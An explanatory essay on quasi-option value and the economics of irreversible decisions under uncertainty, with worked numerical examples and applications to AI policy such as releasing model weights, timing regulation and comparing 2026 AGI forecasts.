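# Irreversibility, quasi-option value and keeping future choices open in AI policy

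## The choice between acting now and waiting

An irreversible choice is one that people cannot undo, or can undo only with great difficulty or after a long time. If the person choosing will know more later, making such a choice now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this loss, as did Claude Henry, and environmental economists call the gain from waiting and learning *quasi-option value*. The idea has since spread to business investment, climate policy and AI. In AI policy, it bears on how fast companies should build and release powerful systems, and equally on how soon governments should commit to laws and treaties about them.

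A company that has trained a capable language model may have to decide whether to publish its weights this year or next. The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can copy, run and modify the model. The company does not know how people will use it. Researchers and small firms might build useful things on it, and criminals might use it to break into hospital computers. The company would learn more from another year of testing and of watching what people do with comparable models. But once people have downloaded the weights, the company cannot recall the copies, whatever it learns later.

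Uncertainty, learning and irreversibility are the three conditions that matter in *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis. Learning is essential because delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce the uncertainty. Irreversibility is a matter of degree. For example, a forest that farmers have cleared may grow back and look much as it did, but with a different ecology.

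### Expected value, discounting, belief and net present value

In a hypothetical version of the company's problem, publishing the model this year brings benefits worth $60 million, $10 million of them in the first year. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it also causes $450 million of harm in later years.

*Expected value* is the average outcome, with each possibility weighted by its probability:

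- Safe model: 0.9 × 60 = 54
- Dangerous model: 0.1 × (60 − 450) = −39

The sum is plus $15 million. This is the average over many such releases, and no single release would produce it.

*Discounting* converts future amounts into their value today. At 5% a year, $105 next year is worth $100 now, because $100 in the bank would grow to $105. Over long periods, the choice of rate can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. A harm of $450 million in fifty years is valued at about $39 million today at 5%, and about $274 million at 1%.

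The 10% is the company's *prior belief*, the probability it assigns before new evidence. Suppose that 10 out of 100 such models are dangerous, and that a year-long test flags 8 of those 10 but also wrongly flags 9 of the 90 safe ones. If the test flags the company's model, the *updated belief* that it is dangerous is 8 in 17, or 47%. If it doesn't, the updated belief is 2 in 83, or about 2%. The company should withhold the weights at 47% and publish them at 2%. The test is valuable for this decision because its result can change what the company does, and it would have no such value if the company would publish either way.

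The two updated beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, average to the original 10%. Someone whose prior already reflects all the evidence can expect to change their mind, but not in a particular direction.

*Net present value* is expected benefits minus expected costs, with later amounts discounted to today's value. The usual rule is to go ahead if the result is positive.

### The option that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out

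The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give a small example of how that rule goes wrong, retold on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever, starting at once. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%, so $200 a year for ever, starting next year, is worth $2,000 now.

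- Invest now: −1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = 600
- Wait, and invest only if the price rises: 0.5 × (−1,600 + 300 + 3,000) ÷ 1.1 = 773

Waiting is worth $173 more than building the factory now. An analyst who asks only whether the factory is worth building will miss this and build it, because the answer is yes. If the firm waits, it loses this year's sale but avoids the risk of paying $1,600 for a factory whose output is worth $1,100.

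Most cost-benefit studies nevertheless leave out the option of waiting, as the OECD explains with the example of a forest that a government could turn into farmland. Analysts compare the expected value of clearing the forest now with that of preserving it for ever, and choose the larger. They don't consider keeping the forest this year and deciding next year. Including that option makes clearing now harder to justify. It also weakens the case for a permanent promise to preserve the forest. As long as some possible finding would favour farmland, waiting is better than the promise, because a government that waits can always go on preserving.

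The company with the model is in the same position. Publishing now has an expected value of $15 million and never publishing has a value of zero, so a now-or-never analysis favours publication. Suppose instead that the company waits a year, and that there is a 50% chance that the year's work reveals whether the model is dangerous. (Discounting over a single year makes little difference here.)

- If the company learns the answer, it publishes only a safe model: 0.9 × 50 = 45
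- If it learns nothing, it publishes anyway: 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (50 − 450) = 5

Waiting therefore has an expected value of $25 million, halfway between the two. If the company had no chance of learning anything during the year, waiting would be worth only $5 million, and it should publish at once.

A short inequality gives the same answer. Delay pays when

**B < p × H × L × R**

where B is the benefit forgone by waiting, p the chance of harm, H the size of the harm, L the chance that waiting reveals the harm in time, and R the chance that an early step cannot be reversed. In the example B is 10 and p is 0.1. H is 400, because withholding a dangerous model prevents 450 of harm but also sacrifices 50 of later benefits. L is 0.5, and R is 1. The right-hand side comes to 20, twice the cost of waiting.

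The product includes R because a company has less need to wait if it can release its model, find the problem and then withdraw the model. With R at 0.4, the right-hand side falls to 8 and delay is no longer worthwhile. Lowering L to 0.2 while R stays at 1 has the same effect. The inequality also assumes that the company will gain the knowledge whether or not it releases the model. If only use can reveal the harm, the company may know no more after a year's delay than it did before.

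### Steps in AI development and laws about AI

This arithmetic also applies outside technology. A law, a treaty or a new agency can be hard to undo, and its effects can be just as uncertain when legislators vote on it. Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility, as the OECD points out, because money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered if warming turns out to be mild, and warming that happens while governments wait can't be reversed.

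The two sides of the AI policy argument each use half of this reasoning. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want an industry-wide pause on the most advanced AI development, followed by an international agreement. They worry that humanity could lose control of its future before anyone has learned how to keep it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, makes a parallel argument for delaying rules until people understand the technology better. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

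Both arguments have the right form, so choosing between them requires facts about which act is harder to reverse and which delay would teach more. However, the forest stays as it is while the government deliberates, whereas AI companies keep training and releasing models while legislators wait, so postponing a law can allow irreversible steps in AI development. This is awkward for Hassabis, who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. That leaves little time to study the technology before legislating.

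In a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Gibson and Tang propose a middle course between acting now and waiting. They find that standard cost-benefit analysis is hard to apply to AI regulation because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and the worst outcomes so severe. They recommend leaning towards caution, and treat regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. On that view, a government can pass a law now that it expects to reopen, rather than choose between a permanent law and none. This works only if the government monitors the results and reopening the law is politically possible.

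### How far apart the forecasts are

How long a decision-maker can safely wait depends on how soon AI will become much more powerful, and informed people differ by decades on when that will be. Three sets of forecasts published in 2026 show the range. The first is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveys a standing panel of specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong prediction records. The second is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). The third is a survey of 1,580 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, summarised in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024.

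| Source | What the forecast is of | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Most panel members agree that AGI exists: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The date assumes that this happens before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80%. | 2050 |
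| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A "Superhuman AI Researcher": an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. | 2027 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Every occupation can be automated. | 2098 |

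Some of the spread comes from the definitions. The last two rows come from the same survey, yet their dates are 56 years apart, and the researchers who ran it say they do not know why the gap is so large. Taking over AI research is also a narrower achievement than outperforming professionals in every office job.

Different definitions do not fully explain the gap between these forecasts. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a fairly similar event, AGI, and the median expert gave it only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century. The Institute's event is stricter because it requires a product on sale and majority agreement, but that can hardly explain a difference of more than a decade.

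Timing explains some of the rest, because the panel answered in the spring, before METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the results of its 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic on 5 November. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland moved his median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, chiefly because of this report. That is a large change to base mainly on one source. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

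The technology writer Naam disputes the fast forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks. Naam cites usage data from inside OpenAI and Google as showing that AI completes much shorter pieces of real work than those forecasts project, and that the gap is widening. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The recent record, however, favours the faster forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to move the panel's 2050 date somewhat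 earlier. It is weaker evidence about 2027, because predicting the next year's capabilities is a different skill from predicting when AI research will be automated.

Forecasters have repeatedly moved their dates earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project shortened its dates slightly again in August, and the large revision came in November. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Hassabis's forecast was five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May, and 2028 or 2029 in October. Repeated revisions in one direction can be bad luck, but they can also result from people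 reacting too little to each piece of news. Zvi suspects that people reacted too little, and thinks many of those who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier.

The size of the danger is as uncertain as the date, and the two are connected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that by 2100 AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If the danger from a single release varied in the same proportion, p in the inequality would vary fivefold, and so would the largest benefit a company or government should be willing to give up to wait.

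## Quasi-option value and how it is calculated

The inequality B < p × H × L × R is a simple case of a result that economists first proved about wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher began with the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated an uncertain quantity as a known one. They asked how cost-benefit analysis should change when a project's environmental cost is uncertain, and concluded that in certain important cases the uncertainty lowers the project's net benefits and an efficient policy will then generally restrict the project somewhat.

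Henry made the same point, that the prospect of learning more should make a decision-maker keep more choices open today, and called it the *irreversibility effect*. In *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, Henry (1974) called the extra value of keeping the choice open "option value". Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value" because "option value" already meant something else in environmental economics.

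### The 1974 result

The model concerns a tract of wild land that a government can develop or preserve in each of two periods. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate it in a clearer notation, with these assumptions:

- Development is irreversible. Land that the government develops in the first period stays developed in the second.
- The government knows the benefits of development in the first period, but not in the second.
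- Benefits are proportional to the amount of land developed. The best choice is therefore always to develop all of it or none of it.
- The government learns the true second-period benefits before the second period begins, whatever it did in the first.
- The government maximises expected benefits. It is *risk-neutral*, which means that it would pay nothing extra to replace a gamble with its average outcome.

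The last assumption is less restrictive than it looks because, as Fisher and Hanemann point out, the benefits need not be sums of money. The same argument holds if the analyst measures them in units of wellbeing that already reflect a dislike of risk.

The assumption about learning matters more. Fisher and Hanemann have in mind a wild species that may turn out to be valuable, perhaps as a medicine. Biologists would find this out by studying the species, not by clearing its habitat. If the government could learn only by developing the land, the case for some early development would be stronger.

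To see why the result holds, imagine two governments that face the same choice, only one of which expects to learn. Developing now is worth the same to both, because neither has any choice left afterwards. Preserving is worth at least as much to the government that will learn, because it can pick the better use of the land in each case. The other government must pick one use for all cases. In symbols,

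E[max(preserve, develop)] ≥ max(E[preserve], E[develop])

where E stands for the expected value. The average of the best outcomes is never lower than the best of the average outcomes.

So the government that expects to learn will preserve the land whenever the other government would, and in some cases where the other would develop it. The difference between the two sides of the formula is the quasi-option value. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) warns that some of the conclusions need modifying when the government can develop any fraction of the land instead of all or nothing.

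### Four values and one rule

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, reduces the problem to four expected values, all seen from the first period. V(1) is the value of acting in the first period. The other three are values of holding off, written V(0) with a letter added: *l* if the decision-maker can act later and will have learned by then, *p* if it can act later but will have learned nothing, and *n* if the choice is now or never.

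The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A company can take a step now, such as publishing a model's weights, or wait one period. Acting now brings an immediate benefit of 10, which the company loses if it waits. The step later proves either good (probability 0.8, value 100) or harmful (probability 0.2, value −300). Suppose at first that waiting always reveals which it is and that nobody can undo an early step. The values could be in millions of dollars and are not discounted.

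| Course of action | Symbol | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | V(1) | 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 30 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | Vˡ(0) | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then decide | Vᵖ(0) | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 |
| Never act | Vⁿ(0) | 0 |

In the second row, the company takes the step if it proves good and drops it if it proves harmful. In the third row, the company has to decide without knowing which it will be, and it goes ahead because 20 is better than nothing.

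A company that expects to learn should act now only if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Subtracting the value of never acting from both sides, and splitting the right-hand side in two, gives

V(1) − Vⁿ(0) > [Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)] + [Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)]

The left-hand side is the ordinary net present value, which compares acting now with never acting. The first bracket is the quasi-option value, the gain from learning for someone who has waited. Traeger calls the second bracket the *simple option value*. It is the value of still being able to act later, even if nothing new comes to light. The rule is therefore:

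**Act now only if net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value.**

In the example, the net present value is 30, the quasi-option value is 80 − 20 = 60, and the simple option value is 20 − 0 = 20. Since 30 is less than 80, the company should wait.

The net present value should be compared with the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. The simple option value is easy to forget, and leaving it out can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the immediate benefit were 45 instead of 10. The net present value would be 65, which is more than the quasi-option value of 60, and the company might conclude that it should act. But waiting would still be worth 80, which is more than 65.

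The rule includes the simple option value because a company that waits can still take the step later, so it does not give up the whole net present value. It gives up 30 − 20 = 10, which is the cost of delay and the B in the inequality. In shorter form, the rule is that a company should act now only if the cost of delay is greater than the quasi-option value.

The widget factory, where waiting was worth $173 more than building at once, gives a similar result. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) calculates an expected value of $545 for a firm that waits a year but learns nothing about the price. This is the simple option value, and the quasi-option value, which is the value of learning, is about $227. Together they come to $773 (after rounding), compared with a net present value of $600 from building at once. Learning is worth about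 four times the roughly $55 lost through delay.

Sometimes the only thing lost by delay is time. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and is equally likely to pay 4 or nothing, and a delayed project has the same costs and payoffs one period later. If β is the value today of 1 received next period, the net present value of starting now is 1, the simple option value is β and the quasi-option value is β/2. Waiting is better if the two option values add up to more than 1, which is true for any interest rate below 50% per period. A period here is however long it takes to learn which payoff the project will have, so waiting might be worthwhile if that takes one year but not if it takes twenty.

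### Why a positive quasi-option value may not justify waiting

Quasi-option value can't be negative, because a decision-maker can ignore new information. The economist A. Myrick Freeman appeared to dispute this in 1984. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, replied that Freeman had confused quasi-option value with the net advantage of waiting, which can be negative.

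Raising the immediate benefit in the example to 70 shows the difference. Acting now is then worth 90. Waiting is still worth 80 with learning and 20 without, so the quasi-option value is still 60. But the net advantage of waiting is −10, so the company should act at once, even though the step is irreversible and it would have learned something by waiting. Arrow and Fisher had already allowed for this in a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, where they wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

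Fisher and Hanemann also describe quasi-option value as a tax. If the immediate benefit is again 10 and the company's managers ignore the prospect of learning, they value acting at 30 and waiting at 20, so they act. A tax of 60 on acting now would reduce its value to −30, and the managers would wait. Waiting would then be worth 50 more than acting, the same difference that managers who accounted for learning would have calculated without the tax (80 against 30).

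The tax corrects for leaving out the value of learning, so an analyst who has already included that value shouldn't apply it. If the analyst has calculated that waiting is worth 80 with learning included, adding another 60 would count the learning twice. Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a proper decision analysis, not a separate benefit to estimate and add.

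The quasi-option value depends on what the company would do without news. If it would go ahead, only bad news can change its decision, so the learning is worth the expected loss avoided. If it would hold back, only good news can, and the learning is worth the expected gain made possible. With two outcomes, the quasi-option value is the smaller of these amounts. In the example, the expected loss is 0.2 × 300 = 60 and the expected gain is 0.8 × 100 = 80, so the quasi-option value is 60.

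The next table varies the chance of harm and keeps everything else the same.

| Chance of harm | Net present value of acting now | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 102 | 92 | 6 | Act now |
| 5% | 90 | 80 | 15 | Wait |
| 20% | 30 | 20 | 60 | Wait |
| 25% | 10 | 0 | 75 | Wait |
| 50% | −90 | 0 | 50 | Wait |

Waiting becomes worthwhile once the chance of harm, p, passes about 3.3%, where the expected loss of 300p equals the 10 lost by delaying. The quasi-option value is highest at 25%, where a company without news would be indifferent between going ahead and holding back. At 50% the value is lower, even though the case against acting now is much stronger, because an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already reject the step, with its net present value of −90. Waiting then adds only the chance of discovering that the step is safe.

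As with the year-long test of a model, learning is worth nothing if no result could change the decision. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in a paper also called *Quasi-Option Value*, finds the same in a more general model of resource use over many periods. The prospect of better information favours flexibility only if some possible news would support more extraction and some would support less. News that favours preservation does not have to be likely. Graham-Tomasi's example is tropical rainforest, where the prospect of better research is a reason to conserve more today, even though the research may find the forest less valuable than people now think.

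### Partial learning and partial reversibility

L (the chance of discovering a harm in time) can be below 1 because waiting rarely guarantees an answer, and R (the chance of irreversibility) can be below 1 because a company can undo some early steps. Suppose for now that the company would learn equally well whether it waited or acted.

A company that waits avoids the harm if it learns of it, and suffers the harm otherwise:

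Waiting = 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 × (1 − L) = 20 + 60L

A company that acts now avoids the harm only if it learns of it and can also reverse the step, which has a chance of L × (1 − R):

Acting now = 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 × (1 − L × (1 − R)) = 30 + 60L − 60LR

Waiting is better when 20 + 60L is greater than 30 + 60L − 60LR, that is, when

**10 < 60 × L × R**

This is B < p × H × L × R with B = 10, p = 0.2 and H = 300. Learning is worth 60L to a company that has waited. A company that has acted still gets part of that value, 60L × (1 − R), because it may be able to withdraw. Acting early therefore loses only the difference, 60LR.

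Dividing both sides by 60 shows that delay is worthwhile only if L × R is greater than one sixth. If there is an even chance that waiting would reveal the harm, the chance of irreversibility must be above one third. If the chance of irreversibility is one quarter, L must be above two thirds. If L is below one sixth, the company should act now however irreversible the step is, because by waiting it would give up 10 for information that it probably won't get.

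The derivation assumes, among other conditions, that the company would go ahead if no bad news came. In the example this holds for any L, because going ahead is worth 20 even to a company that has learned nothing. It can fail when harm is more likely. If the chance of harm is 0.3, reversal is impossible and L is only 0.05, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.3 × 300 × 0.05 = 4.5, which is less than 10 and so seems to favour acting now. But acting now has an expected value of 10 + 70 − 90 = −10, and the company would do better never to take the step. The inequality is therefore a test of timing for steps that are worth taking on present evidence, or that would become so after a period without bad news.

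Both calculations also use the same L. Where real use teaches more than waiting, acting now needs a higher L of its own.

The formula also holds only if reversal is free and happens before the harm is done. If a company can always withdraw its product but withdrawal prevents only 40% of the harm, the result is the same as when R is 0.6. If withdrawal is costly, early action is less attractive than the formula implies.

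Finally, the formula assumes that the investigation never condemns a good step. Suppose that it reveals half of the harmful steps but also wrongly condemns a tenth of the good ones. For a wholly irreversible step, the right-hand side falls from 30 to 22, because the false alarms remove 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8 of expected benefit. Waiting is still better here, but with many more false alarms, acting now would be better.

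### An attempt to put numbers on real land

Most examples in this literature are invented, and the best-known attempt at a realistic one, Fisher and Hanemann (1989), is still partly invented. It concerns a wild relative of corn that grows in a remote part of the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico. The plant is perennial, so a hybrid bred from it might make corn cheaper to grow. Developing the land could have wiped out the plant.

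Fisher and Hanemann combined published estimates of supply and demand for American corn with their own assumptions about the other inputs. They assumed that preservation had a 25% chance of producing any benefit from a new corn, up to $6.82 billion a year, and that development had a 90% chance of a positive benefit, up to $7 billion. The expected future benefits were $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development.

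On these figures development looks four times as valuable, but leaving the land alone for now has a quasi-option value of $0.328 billion, because the corn may turn out to be worth more than whatever replaces it. A government that expects to learn should therefore develop at once only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion, whereas a government that ignored learning would develop if they were greater by any amount.

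The $0.328 billion estimate is only as reliable as the probabilities it assumes. Fisher and Hanemann also admit to "cheating", because botanists had already found the plant, and they suggest reading the figure as the option value in 1976, the year before the plant was discovered. The exercise shows that an analyst must specify a range of outcomes for each course of action and have some idea of when the answer will arrive. Using a single best guess for each course of action would have given a quasi-option value of zero.

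They also suggest asking the decision-maker how much she would pay for information about future benefits, on the understanding that she would receive it before the later decision and would not develop the land in the meantime. But the most she would pay for the information may differ from the least she would accept to go without it, if she does not regard money as a perfect substitute for knowledge or for wild land.

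### Other values with similar names

Burton Weisbrod introduced the older concept of "option value" in 1964. It is the amount that people may pay, above the expected benefit, to make sure that something will be available if they want it. Someone who may or may not visit a national park might pay to keep it open, much as people buy insurance. Graham-Tomasi explains that option value comes from risk aversion, whereas Arrow and Fisher derived quasi-option value for a risk-neutral decision-maker. Option value also involves no learning. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, notes that it can be negative. A person who would want the park mainly in years when she is already well off may pay less than the expected benefit, because she would also have to pay for the guarantee in years when she has less money.

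*Real option value* comes from the study of business investment. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) observes that most investment spending is largely irreversible and that firms can usually postpone it while they wait for news about prices and costs. Dixit and Pindyck measure real option value as the best a firm can do if it may invest now or later, minus the best it can do if it must invest now or never. In the example with an immediate benefit of 10, real option value is 80 − 30 = 50. The quasi-option value is 60, which is higher by 10 because real option value already deducts the immediate benefit lost by waiting.

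Mensink and Requate pointed out in 2005 that the two values differ, and Fisher, who had argued in the 1997 paper that they are equivalent, conceded the point the same year. Fisher's proof compares the best choice with learning to the best choice without it, then cancels the terms the two have in common. Those terms cancel only if waiting is the best choice in both cases. In the example, a company that expects to learn nothing would act now, so the comparison is between 80 and 30, and the result is 50 instead of 60.

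Real option value is the simpler guide to a single decision, because a positive value means that it is better to wait. Traeger thinks that quasi-option value and simple option value are likely to be more useful for understanding why. That seems right for public policy, where one side may doubt that we would learn anything by waiting while the other doubts that delay would do much harm. They could not tell from a single figure of 50 where they disagree.

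The *value of information* is the amount by which learning improves the decision-maker's best result. A company that expects to learn can get 80 by waiting, while the best it can do otherwise is 30, by acting now. The information is therefore worth 50, which is the most the company should pay for a study that would settle the question. The quasi-option value is higher, at 60, because it compares the 80 from waiting and learning with the 20 from waiting without learning. If the immediate benefit were 70, the company would act now whether or not it expected to learn, so the value of information would be zero, but the quasi-option value would still be 60.

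Fisher and Hanemann prove that quasi-option value is never smaller than the value of information. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* says Hanemann is wrong about this, but it treats the value of information as identical to real option value. The two are easy to confuse because both are 50 in the running example, but they differ if acting now brings an extra loss of 10 instead of a gain of 10. Acting now is then worth only 10, and waiting is worth 80 with learning and 20 without. The real option value is 80 − 10 = 70, while the value of information and the quasi-option value are both 80 − 20 = 60. Real option value can therefore exceed quasi-option value, as the finance paper says, but Hanemann's claim about the value of information is still correct.

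The precautionary principle is a policy rule and does not produce a number. Its many versions share the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. The principle can lead to the same advice as quasi-option value, but for a different reason. If waiting could teach the company nothing, quasi-option value is zero and the company should act now, despite a 20% chance of losing 300. Someone who holds a strong version of the precautionary principle would still refuse to act. They would need to justify that refusal with an argument about how to treat severe losses, because there is nothing to learn by waiting.

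Some statements of the precautionary principle also refer to irreversibility. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that the idea remains poorly defined, since time runs in one direction and every loss is in a sense irreversible. The calculation uses the word more narrowly, and R covers only the loss of the ability to respond to bad news. A company that waits can never recover the 10 it would have earned, but that loss counts as part of the cost of delay.

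## When the prospect of learning does not favour caution

Arrow and Fisher's 1974 proof concerned a government that develops all of a tract of land or none of it. As a general claim, the irreversibility effect is much broader: the more a decision-maker expects to learn, the less she should commit herself to today. The proof supports this only under several premises:

- The first choice is all or nothing.
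- The first step affects later welfare only by removing options.
- Holding back removes no options, because the decision-maker can always take the step later.
- Nobody can undo the step at any price.
- The decision-maker learns the same amount whether or not she takes the step.

Economists have since dropped each of the first four premises, and in some of their models the prospect of learning is a reason to commit to more today. The last premise fails when people learn about a technology only by using it. None of these models concerns AI, so they apply to it only by analogy.

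Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, dropped the assumption that waiting keeps every option open. In their example, an authority can control a lake's pollution now or wait, and waiting may damage the lake permanently. They calculated the value of future information both for an authority that acts now and for one that waits. The prospect of learning favours whichever choice makes that information more valuable, which in this example is acting now.

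When a company may be unable to reverse a step, the same comparison favours waiting, because information is worth less once the company has acted. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) extends the idea to choices about how much to commit. The prospect of learning favours a smaller first commitment if information becomes steadily less valuable as that commitment grows, and a larger one if information becomes steadily more valuable.

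### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found a general test. A decision-maker chooses the size of an early commitment, x. She then receives news, revises her beliefs to b and makes a second choice. J(x, b) is the best expected outcome she can still reach. Its slope, Jₓ(x, b), is how much one more unit of early commitment adds to that outcome or takes away from it. Provided that J is well behaved in x, the results are:

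- If Jₓ is concave in b, better information lowers the best x or leaves it unchanged.
- If Jₓ is convex in b, better information raises the best x or leaves it unchanged.
- If Jₓ is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the information.

Better information spreads beliefs out, so someone who would otherwise have stayed at 50% might end up at 10% or 90%. A concave curve bends downwards, so its average height at 10% and 90% is lower than its height at 50%. If Jₓ is concave, an extra unit of early commitment is therefore worth less, on average, to someone who will get better information, and if Jₓ is convex, it is worth more.

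Epstein applied the test to a planner who can pave any amount of farmland but can't turn a highway back into a farm. In a hypothetical version, the planner is deciding whether to pave one more hectare this year. Next year that hectare is equally likely to be worth 4 more as highway or 6 more as farmland.

- If no news will come, the planner would keep the hectare as farmland next year, because farmland is worth 1 more on average. Paving it early therefore costs 1.
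- If news will come and it favours the highway, the planner would pave the hectare then anyway, so early paving costs nothing. If the news favours farmland, early paving costs 6. The average is 3.

The planner who expects to learn more should pave less this year. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, reached a similar conclusion about wild land that a government can divide, again under added assumptions. So allowing partial development doesn't by itself overturn the 1974 result. The result in Epstein's highway model depends on this year's paving affecting next year only by limiting how much farmland is left.

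The prospect of learning can have opposing effects on how much a person saves. Spending is irreversible, because money she spends this year is gone. If she will soon learn more about what her investments will earn, she has a reason to save more, because she will be able to use her savings better. But she also has a reason to spend more now, because using her savings better will make her better off in future.

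Epstein found that the effect of expecting better information on saving depends on the saver's *relative risk aversion*, usually written γ. At γ = 1, she is indifferent between her current consumption and a coin toss that would either double or halve it. She would refuse the toss if γ were above 1 and accept it if γ were below 1. The prospect of better information raises saving if γ is below 1, lowers it if γ is above 1 and has no effect if γ is exactly 1.

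Epstein also compared two firms that order equipment before they know what price their product will fetch. The first can order more equipment later at a higher price, and better information makes its initial order smaller. The second can order equipment only once, but can choose how many workers to employ after it gets news about the price of its product. If workers are a poor substitute for machines, better information can make the second firm's order larger, because a firm with too few machines can do little with good news.

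An AI company deciding how large a data centre to build may expect to learn more about demand later. That is a reason to start small if the company can buy more chips at short notice. But if chips take years to arrive, it may be a reason to build a larger data centre today, even though the company could not recover the money it spent.

### Reversal at a price

Many early steps can be undone, but at a cost. *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (Mäler, 2002) considers a resource that people can restore at a constant cost per unit. The slope in Epstein's test is then neither concave nor convex, so we can't draw a general conclusion about whether learning favours restraint.

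The prospect of learning can favour taking an early step. A hypothetical bank is deciding whether to replace one more customer service team with AI agents this year. In later years, the change will impose a burden of either 1 or 5, with equal probability, and bringing the team back would cost 4. If the bank learns nothing, it expects a burden of 3 and keeps the agents. If it learns which burden it faces, it keeps the agents when the burden is 1 and pays 4 to bring the team back when the burden is 5, for an average loss of 2.5. Learning lowers the expected loss from the early step because the bank can limit the worst loss. Whether the bank should take the step still depends on this year's savings.

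Mäler goes further and concludes that more learning increases early use when that use is small and reduces it when it is large. This conclusion is unreliable because Mäler examines how the slope changes with the amount of early use, whereas Epstein's condition is about how the slope changes with beliefs.

### Stocks that build up

The prospect of learning more about climate damage doesn't necessarily justify sharper cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, although some economists had argued from the irreversibility effect that it does. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem doesn't determine whether learning favours more abatement or less. They derived a separate condition under which the irreversibility effect does hold.

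Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, explain how warming differs from land development. A government that has developed too much land may want some of it back and be unable to get it. A government would face the same problem with warming only if it wanted to remove more greenhouse gas from the air than it emitted, which they think is unlikely. A government that emits too much today will more probably have to make deeper cuts later, which is expensive but possible. The constraint that drives the 1974 result may therefore never bind, and the prospect of learning can even justify higher emissions now.

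Dependence on AI can build up in a similar way. Suppose a tax agency is gradually handing its casework to AI and can't easily replace the staff it lets go. After a year of study, it will know whether the best share to automate is 20% or 60%. If it automates 15% this year, it can still reach either share, so the prospect of learning gives it no reason to do less. If it automates 30% and the best share turns out to be 20%, it will have automated 10 percentage points too much.

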